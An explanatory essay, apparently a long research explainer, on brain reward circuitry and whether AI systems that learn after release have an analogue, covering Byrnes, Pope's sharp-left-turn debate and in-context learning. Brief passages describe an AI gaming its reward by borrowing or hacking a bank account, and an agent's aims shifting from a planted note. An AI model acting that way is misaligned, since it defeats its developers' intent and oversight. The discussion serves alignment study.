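# Do AI systems that learn in use have anything like innate reward circuitry?

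## What is innate reward circuitry, and how does it steer learning?

Innate reward circuitry is the set of brain circuits, laid down by the genome, that score experience as good or bad and so drive learning. Pain, the pleasure of sugar and the discomfort of being alone all depend on such circuits. Neuroscientists study them mostly in mice. They interest researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because any learning system needs some signal that separates better outcomes from worse ones. Finding such a signal has become a more practical problem now that AI systems learn after release, from the text they read, from notes they store and, in some products, from further training during use.

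Natural selection favors genomes that leave more descendants, and that feedback comes only once per generation. Yet people learn most of what they do within one lifetime, including their language, their trade and whom to trust, and selection does not correct a child who mispronounces a word. Animals could not learn directly from rewards for survival and reproduction either, according to an essay on the brain's training signals in the magazine Asterisk. Those rewards would come far too late, because by the time an animal could learn from them, it would be dead or failing to mate.

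The genome cannot directly make people want descendants. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that each brain learns the concept of a descendant, so no gene can specify in advance which neurons will hold it, and some people never form the concept at all. A genome can instead specify a reaction to a cue that a simple circuit can detect, such as sugar on the tongue, damage to the skin or the touch of another animal. In ancestral conditions, animals that sought or avoided the right cues tended to leave more descendants.

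### Hunger, pain and company

Human newborns suck their lips when they taste something sweet and grimace at something bitter, according to *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice*. The reaction is innate, but its strength depends on the state of the body. In *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification*, Fu, Iwai and colleagues (2019) gave mice ten seconds at a spout and counted their licks. Mice that had fasted for 23 hours licked a moderately sweet solution more than fed mice did, and they tolerated more bitterness. When the team switched on a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, the same two changes appeared. The preference for sweetness rose even when the sweetener contained no calories.

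Sweetness is therefore an unreliable sign of nutrition, and the gut provides a check on it. ASBMB's *The neurons that make us feel hangry* describes an experiment in which mice ate an artificially sweetened gel. The gel quieted their hunger neurons at first, but each bite had less effect as the mice learned that no nutrients followed. Calories in the gut quieted the same neurons more reliably.

The parabrachial nucleus, in the brainstem, is one of the main relays for pain and passes danger signals on to the rest of the brain. In *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used light to activate a set of neurons there, and the mice froze, typically within half a second. When the researchers played a 10-kilohertz tone before turning on the light, the mice soon began to freeze at the tone. Mice have no innate fear of that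 tone. The innate circuit provided the unpleasant signal, and the mice learned to associate it with the sound that came just before. This test used only four mice and four controls, but the result matches earlier work on the same neurons.

Social feeling has similar circuitry. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) housed adult female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them with their siblings. The longer the isolation, the more contact the mice sought afterwards, though an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. The team found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that drive this behavior. One group is active during isolation, and mice avoided a chamber where the researchers switched it on. Mice preferred a chamber paired with activation of the second group, which is active at reunion.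 These reunion neurons connect to the midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger with a central role in reward, and dopamine rose when the mice met.

This circuit relies in large part on gentle touch, a crude cue for the presence of other mice. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still behaved as if they had been alone. But a tunnel lined with soft cloth silenced more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and reduced the mice's later search for company.

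### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes generalises from findings like these to the whole brain, which he divides into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026). By his account, the Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, with the cortex and striatum together making up about 80 per cent and the cerebellum about 10. These parts "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through within-lifetime learning. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from birth, runs reflexes and sends the signals that the Learning Subsystem learns from.

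A cortex that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because the genome still provides the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which different areas learn. On this account, the genome does not provide content. Byrnes compares humans with squirrels, whose broadly similar learning systems produce very different skills because their rewards differ. Status is among the rewards for humans, and burying nuts is among those for squirrels. He admits that this is oversimplified. Engineers see the same effect when one learning algorithm masters either chess or Go, depending on which game supplies the score.

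Byrnes argues that the division also explains why mammals process vision twice, in the visual cortex and in a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus, which some writers consider clumsy design. A mouse benefits from an inborn tendency to run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome cannot connect this response to the visual cortex, because it cannot specify which neurons there, if any, will come to represent such a shape. The response therefore needs a separate detector whose wiring is fixed in advance.

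Neuroscientists broadly accept that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, threat and social need, and that signals from these circuits drive learning elsewhere in the brain. Byrnes also proposes, explicitly as a hypothesis, that practically the whole cortex, striatum and cerebellum start without useful content. He cites reviews that attribute most newborn behaviour to regions below the cortex. He also argues that a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly dictate the exact connections of each of the cerebellum's granule cells, small neurons that number about 50 billion. His confidence rests mostly on how many facts the hypothesis has helped him explain, which is weaker support than an experiment would give because he is judging his own explanations.

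Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, as Byrnes acknowledges, because they hold that the cortex comes with specialised modules. Other researchers describe evolution as a form of "pretraining" that gives the cortex a head start. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory "far from validated in its details". In support of the theory, it cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the species-specific design sits there.

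Signals between the two subsystems run in both directions. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* describes mice that learned to fear a tone paired with a looming shape, an innate threat. They needed a working pathway from the cortex down to the parabrachial danger neurons to learn this, but not to learn fear from an electric shock to the foot. So the cortex can trigger the signal that teaches fear. Byrnes's fuller theory allows for this, since he proposes circuits that learn to predict innate reactions and so connect them with learned ideas. This is how he would explain why an embarrassing mistake in front of a respected colleague feels bad, although no hardwired circuit could represent "colleague". This part of his theory is among the least tested.

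A comparison with AI needs only the more modest claim that some circuits are largely fixed from the start and score experience for other circuits that learn. If Pinker's side is right about the cortex, the genome has means of influence besides reward, and an AI system would have to match those too.

### Reward prediction error

The standard account of how a score turns into learning is the reward prediction error, the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it experienced. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea from early psychology through computer algorithms to the discovery that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a strikingly similar pattern. In its usual form, the error is:

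δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. V(now) is the learned value of the present situation, meaning the reward the animal expects from it, and V(next) is the learned value of the next situation. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. After each step the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now), so a positive error raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it. This fraction is called the learning rate.

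For example, an animal finds a new kind of berry. The taste gives a reward of 1, no later reward follows, and the learning rate is 0.1. Before the first taste, the berry has a learned value of 0, so the error is 1 and the value rises to 0.1. At the second taste, the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each taste closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value after n tastes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After ten tastes, the value is about 0.65 and the error has shrunk to about 0.35, so learning is slower.

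The V(next) term lets value spread backwards in time. Suppose the animal now notices the bush where the berries grow, and γ is 0.9. The bush itself gives no reward, but it leads to something worth 0.65, so the error on seeing it is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, and the bush gains a value of about 0.06. With repetition, the path to the bush gains value, and then so does the landmark at the start of the path. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes this comparison of values at adjacent moments as the core of the method, because it lets an animal learn from its own estimates when no reward is present.

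The innate circuitry for taste, pain or company sets r, the reward in the formula. The animal learns the values of berries, bushes and landmarks. The reward can change with the state of the body. If the animal is full and the same berry yields a reward of only 0.2, an expectation of 0.65 produces an error of −0.45, and the berry's learned value falls.

The standard model matches real dopamine activity well, but not completely. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that some of the model's predictions conflict with experiments, and they propose an alternative. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* presents evidence that dopamine in one part of the striatum reflects an error based on the stimulus alone, rather than on everything the animal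 expects, as in the classic formula. These disputes are about which error the brain computes and how, and both sides are compatible with the broader idea that the gap between an expectation and an innately scored outcome drives learning.

### A yardstick for AI systems

Five properties of innate reward circuitry can help us assess anything that might play the same role in an AI system. This is a working list for that comparison and has no official standing in neuroscience.

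1. The circuitry is specified before learning starts. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that mouse strains differ widely in how much company they seek after isolation.
2. It scores experience as it arrives. A burn hurts straight away, not at the end of a life or a generation.
3. It causes lasting change. The animal behaves differently the next time, after the pain or pleasure itself has passed.
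4. It is hard for the learner to rewrite. A hungry person cannot decide that hunger will feel pleasant from now on.
5. It runs for life. An adult who touches a hot pan learns from it just as a child does.

The claim that the circuitry is hard to rewrite needs the most qualification, because drugs can alter the signal without altering the rule behind it. Liu and colleagues gave isolated mice a substance that keeps released dopamine active for longer, and the animals sought more contact at reunion. Cocaine acts on the same mechanism in people. These drugs don't change what the innate circuits reward, but they do change the signal that the rest of the brain learns from. Contraception, by contrast, leaves both the circuit and the reward of sex in place but prevents the reproduction that selection favoured.

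Ordinary experience can also adjust the circuitry within limits. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, and another in rats that increases the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. The genome already provides for these changes and keeps them narrow. "Hard to rewrite" therefore means that a learner cannot readily change the scoring rule by thinking or wanting. It can still tamper with the signal, or find ways to get the reward without producing the result the reward is meant to encourage.

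### How AI systems learn after training

Weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Training sets them through a great many small changes, each meant to improve the network's output on some measure. The weights are "frozen" when they no longer change.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the text it is reading, called its context, while its weights stay frozen. For example, a model given twenty invoices sorted by a firm's own scheme may sort the next one correctly. It loses that skill when the examples are removed from its context.

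An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with software tools. Agent memory means the notes, files or other records that the agent writes and later reads back into its context. If an agent saves a firm's sorting scheme in a file, it can apply the scheme next month without any change to its weights.

On-the-job reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves during deployment, using a reward computed from real use. Reinforcement learning means learning from a score, as in the berry example, and the rule that produces the score is called the reward function. In the invoice example, the reward function might give 1 point when an accountant accepts the result and 0 otherwise.

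Some researchers argue that a learner's capability can outgrow the signal that first shaped its aims, which is why it matters what steers these forms of learning. Byrnes imagines an AI system whose reward is the balance of a bank account. While the system is weak, the reward produces useful work. Once it is competent enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website, those methods earn the same reward. Contraception is a human example, in which people used their skill to separate the reward of sex from reproduction, although researchers disagree about how far evolution is a fair model for AI training and how well its rewards worked in the first place. A system that learns in use can gain such skill after its developers have finished testing it. Jeff Hawkins shares the two-part picture of the brain but, on Byrnes's reading, concludes that a machine copy of the cortex would be harmless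 because a cortex on its own has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own. A machine also needs a source of motivation to get anything done, and its safety depends on how people design that part.

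## Which stage of an AI system corresponds to a human lifetime of learning?

Whether an AI system has anything like innate reward depends on which part of its history we compare with a human life. Researchers use two comparisons, which lead to different answers.

One comparison treats training as the counterpart of evolution. Training happens before people use the system, and it produces a network that can learn new things quickly, much as evolution produced the brain. Learning in use then corresponds to a human lifetime of learning. Anyone who accepts this comparison should look for a reward signal that operates during use.

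In the other comparison, training corresponds to a lifetime and the code to the genome. Programmers write the network's structure, learning rule and reward function. The network then starts with random weights and acquires its knowledge through training. Byrnes takes this view, putting within-lifetime learning in the same broad class as AlphaZero, a 2017 program that reached expert level by playing board games against itself. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, holds much the same view. In this comparison, the training signal already plays the role of innate reward, because developers design it in advance and it scores behaviour while the network learns.

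| In people | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Programmers choosing and revising code |
| Genome | Trained weights | Code, including the reward function |
| Innate reward circuitry | Whatever the trained weights favour | The training signal |
| Learning during life | Learning in use | Training, plus any later weight updates |

The lifetime comparison fits the engineering better. Evolution found the brain's learning rules by trial and error over many generations. AI developers rarely search that way, because testing each candidate means running a whole training process. People write most of a learning algorithm's source code. Byrnes notes that even ambitious automated searches cover a space of about 100 bits, which is tiny next to the information in that code.

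But if training is the lifetime, the reward stops partway through it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that developers adjust a model's behaviour in big chunks before deployment. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. The training signal therefore has most of the properties of innate reward circuitry but does not run for life. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the released model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories. But such a person still feels pain and pleasure, while a released chatbot usually has no signal of that kind.

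So the two comparisons disagree mainly about training. Both raise the question of what does the scoring after release if a system keeps learning.

One can also count a whole line of models as one learner. A commenter on Byrnes's work suggests that successive versions of a chatbot learn from complaints about and ratings of earlier versions. On this view, the developers are part of the learning process, and their decisions about what to fix serve as its reward. This describes how products improve over the years but leaves out what a single agent learns between releases.

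### Pope's argument from the speed of evolution

In 2023, Pope argued against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI system's abilities will at some point become much more general in a short time, and that the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable will stop working. People who expect this often cite human history. Evolution shaped our ancestors slowly, then human abilities grew rapidly within a few thousand generations, and people started to pursue many things that don't help spread their genes.

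Pope explains that jump by comparing how fast brains and evolution learn. If a brain makes two updates per second, which he considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years (about 630 million seconds), then one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes a single small change to the species. In most animals, nearly everything learned through those updates is lost at death.

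Human culture preserved some of what each generation learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 reached the next generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes. So the jump in human abilities came from an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost, and Pope sees no need to assume that learners generally tend to break away from whatever shaped them.

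He argues that AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run, whose results stay in the weights, instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners. Researchers have tried nested arrangements, in which an outer process prepares a network and an inner process adapts it to each task. One well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one, far less than a billion times more. Later work removed almost all of the inner process and achieved about the same performance.

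Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are the results of separate training runs, because each brain starts afresh and learns from the world it is born into. Pope therefore rejects a common description of contraception and junk food, in which evolution trained humans for the savannah and then deployed them in cities. An AI model that behaves well in tests and badly with customers is a different case, because the same trained system meets both environments.

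For evolution's failure to recur in AI for the same reasons, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Build an inner learner whose objective leaves out the developer's aim, as the brain's rewards leave out reproductive success.
2. Give that inner learner billions of times more optimisation, meaning repeated adjustment towards a better score, than the outer process receives.
3. Let the inner learner run with no supervision, limits or intervention. Evolution never steps in during a life when an animal is learning something useless to its genes.

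He compares a developer who did all this to a carmaker who fits landmines as hubcaps. As a practical test, he suggests looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer process does.

### Do the three conditions hold for learning in use?

Pope was writing mainly about training, but his conditions can also be applied to systems that learn after release.

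The first is an objective that omits the developer's aim. In-context learning and agent memory usually have no separate objective. A model that reads twenty sorted invoices receives no score for working out how they were sorted. Its weights determine what it learns, and developers trained those weights with signals they chose. Pope's condition is not met here because there is no inner objective that could omit the aim. This is only partly reassuring, since there is also no score to correct the model when it learns the wrong lesson.

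In on-the-job reinforcement learning, the developer writes an explicit objective, but it tends to reward a stand-in for what the developer wants. In the invoice example, the stand-in is the accountant's acceptance, and an accountant in a hurry will accept mistakes. Sweetness is a similar stand-in for nutrition. So this condition holds in part, and how far depends on how closely the stand-in matches what the developer wants.

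Some research designs would match a human lifetime of learning more literally. A chatbot normally keeps a record of its internal calculations for everything it has read, which grows with every word. Some researchers want to replace this record with a small neural network that trains as the model reads, so that one machine could handle a lifetime of text. The small network learns to connect each stored item with the cue that should retrieve it. Its objective includes nothing about honesty or helpfulness, but it concerns remembering and does not reward any action, so it resembles the brain's learning from prediction errors about its senses more than hunger or pain.

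The gap in optimisation is much smaller than a factor of a billion in all three forms of learning. A system with frozen weights gets no weight updates during use. On-the-job reinforcement learning uses the same kind of update as training, and it would have to run for far longer than training to approach Pope's ratio.

A less reassuring answer is that a human lifetime of learning could correspond to what a model learns in use. A popular model reads a vast amount of text across its conversations, and in each one it may work out something new about a customer, a codebase or a scientific problem. Most of this is lost when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that no pathway carries what a model learned in context into its weights. By Pope's own account, our ancestors before culture also learned a great deal but passed on hardly any of it. Pope would answer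 that AI developers already keep the results of training, which is true, but that does not cover what models work out after release. If developers build an efficient way to keep that learning, his reasoning gives some grounds to expect ability to rise faster, though it does not follow that the system's aims would change as well.

Supervision is the condition that varies most in practice. Developers can read an agent's memory files, stop it and delete its notes, which has no equivalent in evolution. For weight updates, they can also test the new version before anyone uses it, or keep users' feedback from reaching the weights, as they mostly do now. Transformer considers this a good thing given current limitations, because hostile users could otherwise make a model racist. But these controls matter only when someone uses them. Unless its developer has set up monitoring, an agent that reads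 a thousand web pages overnight and rewrites its own notes has about as much supervision during those hours as an animal has from evolution.

### Two objections to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Pope's conditions are far too strict. He argues that an inner learner could cause trouble without being built deliberately or having a billion times more optimisation, provided it is better at the tasks that matter. He also doubts that supervision would help if the supervisor were weaker than the learner. For example, natural selection acts on human culture, and monastic movements that forbid having children have stayed small. But culture now changes so fast relative to human generations that selection cannot keep it in line with reproduction.

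Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread the list. It sets out what it would take for AI to fail for the same reasons as evolution, and he accepts that an AI system could go wrong for other reasons. His underlying point is about evidence, and he puts it in terms of probability. Let J be the jump in human abilities and G the claim that some general feature of learning systems causes such jumps. Those who cite evolution as a warning need the jump to be likely if G is true and unlikely if it is false:

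P(J | G) ≈ 1 and P(J | not G) ≈ 0

Pope thinks that the waste of learning at death would have produced the jump anyway:

P(J | G) ≈ 1 and P(J | not G) ≈ 1

Evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the odds on G start at 1 to 4. If the jump was nearly certain with G but had only a 5 per cent chance without it, the ratio is about 20 and the odds rise to about 5 to 1. If the jump was nearly certain either way, the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay about the same.

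Mowshowitz argues that we would surely be reassured if humans had progressed slowly and steadily and cared mostly about having descendants, so what happened instead must be at least some evidence for worry. His logic is right, because if an observation would be reassuring, its absence must be at least slightly worrying. How worrying the jump is depends on how likely it was without G, and Pope replies that a world without the jump would contradict nearly all his models of how learning systems gain ability. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read some of Pope's claims too broadly, but they still disagreed about how closely two cases must match before one is evidence about the other.

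Mowshowitz's best objection is that each brain starts learning afresh. If human aims depend so heavily on what each new brain learns from, then an AI system's aims will depend just as heavily on its data and training conditions, which keep changing. Pope was baffled that this counted as an objection, because a system's aims have to come from somewhere, and data and training conditions are exactly what programmers use to influence them. That is a good answer for training, where developers choose most of the data, but a weaker one for learning in use, where customers, websites and other software supply much of it. Pope himself thinks it is riskier for AI systems to refine training data than to help with AI research, since refining the data could set up feedback loops that carry a system away from human values. He expects the risk to be manageable because training on an action mainly makes similar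 actions more likely in similar situations.

The other objection, from AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, challenges Pope's history. Kulveit disputes that genes were the only channel between generations before human culture. Young animals imitate their parents. They also inherit useful microbes, chemical marks on their DNA and, in the case of beavers, dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same movement. Kulveit interprets this as a sign that evolution devoted substantial brain resources to imitation. If animals already had so much machinery for passing on behaviour, it would be odd if a huge gain from passing it on had remained unexploited.

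Kulveit suggests that culture was a new kind of search. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to evolve, which led to fire, trade and specialised work. The decisive event might have been a small discovery rather than an increase in how much people could pass on. As an illustration, he imagines a world where repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes the speaker's family much fitter. People there could have been able to pass on the string for ages before anyone came across it. He concludes that since nobody knows which story is closer to the truth, Pope cannot claim to have explained the jump and then set evolution aside.

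Kulveit offers his account as one plausible history among several, and it does not establish that AI systems will make a similar jump. But it suggests that agent notes that many copies of a model can read and edit are more like a culture than like one person's life. Innate circuitry steers a culture only indirectly, through the people who find its ideas rewarding enough to repeat. The trained weights of the models that read and write the shared notes would have to steer them.

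### Byrnes on the limits of frozen weights

The comparison between learning in use and a human lifetime also assumes that a system can learn a comparable amount in use. Byrnes argued in 2026 that no model with frozen weights can. He defines "real" continual learning as a process that permanently changes a system's adjustable parameters and can keep building new understanding on old. His examples are AlphaZero after a million games of self-play and a person after 20 years in a new career. He says that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the two decades it takes to become a world expert at 35, and that no amount of context could turn GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, into GPT-5.

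Byrnes's main argument concerns imitation. In his example, a program learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting from random play and improving over a million steps. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, is trained on the whole process to predict each next move. Its developers then freeze its weights. Byrnes grants that the transformer may play as well as the program it imitates, but he thinks it would not go on improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that were absent from its training.

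The original program improves because each step changes its weights, and later steps build on those changes. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce this process in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading. An idealised learner that could search every possible computer program would eventually find and run the right learning algorithm, but a transformer is limited to the calculations its own layers can perform. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning produce is to carry them out and actually change the weights.

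Byrnes also imagines putting a giant textbook on a new field of science, quite unlike anything in a model's training data, into the model's context. He is confident that the model could not understand the field well enough to criticise it and build on it. He compares the model to Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who must use a database drawn from a thousand textbooks to design a cheaper laser scanner. Grog can look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he does not know what a laser is. He would first need years of study, which would change his brain.

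Today's models seldom look like Grog because their training covered almost everything people have written down, which makes Byrnes's claim hard to check on ordinary tasks. In the wider debate about language models, someone proposed removing every mention of angular momentum from a training set, then testing whether the model could learn the idea from examples in its context. This would be a fair test of Byrnes's claim, but it would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch.

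### What context and memory can do without new weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues the opposite, that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. It starts from the premise that weight updates during use currently work badly. They tend to cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning damages old skills, or else they have to be very small because a day's work supplies little useful data. Good notes avoid both problems. The essay states this thesis fairly confidently but calls its proposal for training models to use memory a sketch.

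In some respects, models even learn better from context than from changes to their weights. A model that learned in training that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often cannot say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, but it answers easily if the first fact is in its context. Several people in the debate also noted that a model needs far fewer examples to learn from context than from further training.

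There is a mathematical link between the two as well. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, prove that in one modern design, a small patch to a block's weights can reproduce the entire effect of the context on that block. The simplest version takes one line of algebra. Let W be a weight matrix, a the input it would receive without the context, and a + d the input it receives with it. Then the patched matrix

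W + (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

gives the same result for a as the original matrix gives for a + d. The patch has "rank 1", meaning that two lists of numbers are enough to specify it. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, that is 20,000 numbers in place of 64 million.

So a frozen model with a long context can act as though someone had edited its weights. But the equivalent edit depends on the word the model is processing, and it disappears when the context does. The theorem shows that a weight change could match what the context does at a given moment, but Byrnes asks whether a context could match what millions of weight changes do.

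A commenter on his essay gave a reason to think it could not. In ordinary learning, each update depends on the result of the one before. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the context, so the number of successive updates it can imitate is at most proportional to its number of layers.

Written reasoning loosens that limit. Each word the model writes starts another pass through the layers and can build on earlier words. With 100 layers and 10,000 written words, the calculation could in principle be a million layers deep. Byrnes anticipates this and says that 10,000 passes with written reasoning would not change his argument. When another commenter asked whether a much larger transformer might imitate a learning algorithm, he again stressed the millions of steps, which can build on each other in series.

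The depth of the calculation does not settle the matter alone, because a model can add depth by writing out its reasoning. A bigger obstacle is how little information each written word carries from one pass to the next. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries about 17 bits, whereas one training step can adjust every weight in a network. Notes in a file have the same limit as other written words. The model's stored activations hold much more, but a given layer can use only what earlier layers computed, so they do not add depth as written words do. These limits make Byrnes's conclusion plausible for large bodies of new understanding, but they do not prove it, and some commenters told him that he was too sure about what a transformer can or cannot represent.

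The same commenter who asked about larger transformers pointed out that people might once have used Byrnes's argument to rule out software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and models now do some of those. Byrnes replied that a model that has read about two billion lines of code can do such tasks without learning anything new, by combining things it already understands. A person would have to read day and night for a century to get through that much code.

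### Evidence from experiments

Researchers have tried to train networks that keep improving with their weights frozen, and Byrnes has examined some of the results. In one system, GLA, a network learned from the recorded progress of a standard reinforcement learning program, its teacher. A commenter cited a graph in which GLA scored much higher than the teacher. Byrnes objected that the graph probably showed only the beginning of the teacher's run, so GLA could have copied better play from later in the recording. He proposed cutting off the training record while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student keeps improving past that point. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph, though he still thought another result in the paper might show real transfer to new tasks.

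He also cited OmniRL, which trains on many artificially generated tasks and then adapts to new ones without changing its weights. That is closer to learning how to learn, but OmniRL does not beat competent programs trained directly on each task. Another commenter built a small recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, and trained it to imitate a method for choosing between slot machines. Its training covered 50 steps, and it kept learning successfully up to the 100th. That doubles the horizon on a toy problem, but 100 steps is far short of the millions in Byrnes's argument.

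A comparison of continual learning methods from July 2026 tested larger systems. Compressing the context made models more efficient without substantially improving their ability to learn new tasks, which is roughly what Byrnes would expect. Online reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated knowledge, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. Methods that train a model on its own distilled experience accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble revising it. The researchers concluded that models must update their weights to adapt to some changes in the world, but can adapt to others with only better tools and notes around the model.

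Engineers are also developing methods between the two. *Cartridges* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, proposes spending orders of magnitude more computation than usual on a model's stored activations for a long document, such as a patient's medical record. The result takes up far less memory, and the initial computation can be spread over many later questions. In February 2026 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of add-on weights for another. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. A commenter asked whether much larger add-ons might eventually qualify. That seems a fair question, because a store that is big enough and keeps building on its own contents would meet his definition.

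Byrnes's limit applies to knowledge, but a system's aims can change with much less learning. Similarly, a person who took years to become a surgeon can change whom he trusts after one phone call. Suppose an agent reads a note claiming that its employer now cares more about speed than accuracy. The agent already learned about employers, speed and accuracy in training, so the note only has to change whether it puts speed or accuracy first.

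## What steers a model that learns from its context?

When an agent reads a note about speed and accuracy, the text changes the network's temporary activations, which may change the agent's next decision. The agent gets no score for how it interprets the note.

Most of those numbers belong to attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer connect one part of a text with another. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, with closer matches counting for more. The software stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and this store is the record that grows with every word. Whatever a model has learned from its context is in the stored keys and values and the activations computed from them, and its weights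 don't change.

The program that scored the model's outputs in training does not run while a customer uses the model. If the model files a train ticket under "meals" and the accountant types "no, that's travel", the correction enters the context as more text and does not reinforce anything. The model will file the next ticket correctly only if its existing weights make it follow such corrections.

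Researchers have two main accounts of how a model with frozen weights can learn from its context. One describes the calculation inside the layers and the other describes the pattern in the model's answers, so both could be right.

### Attention as gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly makes whichever small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one attention layer can imitate one such step on examples in its context. Their proof uses linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the usual rescaling of the match scores.

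Suppose the task is to find a number w such that y = w × x. The context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right answer is w = 2. Let the error be half the sum of the squared differences:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

Its slope is 5w − 10. Starting from w = 0, the slope is −10, and a step of size 0.1 moves w to 1.0. For a new input of x = 3, the prediction is now 3. At w = 1.0 the slope is −5, so a second step moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. The true answer is 6, and each step halves the remaining gap. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so the same step has size 0.2 in their notation.)

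An attention layer can reach the same prediction without representing w explicitly. Each example's key is its x, its value is its y, and the query is the new input, 3. Multiplying the query by the keys gives match scores of 3 and 6. Weighting the values by these scores gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3, the prediction after one step. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their values, leaving targets of 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation with these targets and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5.

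The team then trained small networks from scratch on random problems of this kind, with ten inputs and ten examples each. After a simple rescaling, the weights of a trained single layer matched the hand-built ones. The layer's accuracy also fell in the same way as gradient descent's when inputs covered a wider range than in training. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs between steps.

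In the example, training supplied the rule, including the step size, and whoever wrote the context supplied the targets. If the writer had put −2 and −4 in place of 2 and 4, the same layer would have moved w to −1.0 and predicted −3, because the rule includes no test of whether a target is worth learning.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a real chatbot. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared learning from examples in the context with real gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways, and concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

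*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result. It derives the weight patch that Goldwaser and colleagues later extended to modern designs, and shows that the equivalent patch's changes, as a model reads more of its context, can be written as gradient descent on an error function. With linear attention and suitable weights, this function is the ordinary squared error of the example above. Outside such cases, finding an error function tells us very little about what objective a model might have. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive changes can be written in this form, and that their formula holds even for a network with random weights. The hardware also never computes the patch.

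### Context as evidence

In the second account, training leaves a model with many concepts, such as characters, tasks and writing styles, and the context changes how much probability each one gets. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula that predicts behaviour. They also included activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. Their formula is:

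log odds of the concept = b + am + γN^(1 − α)

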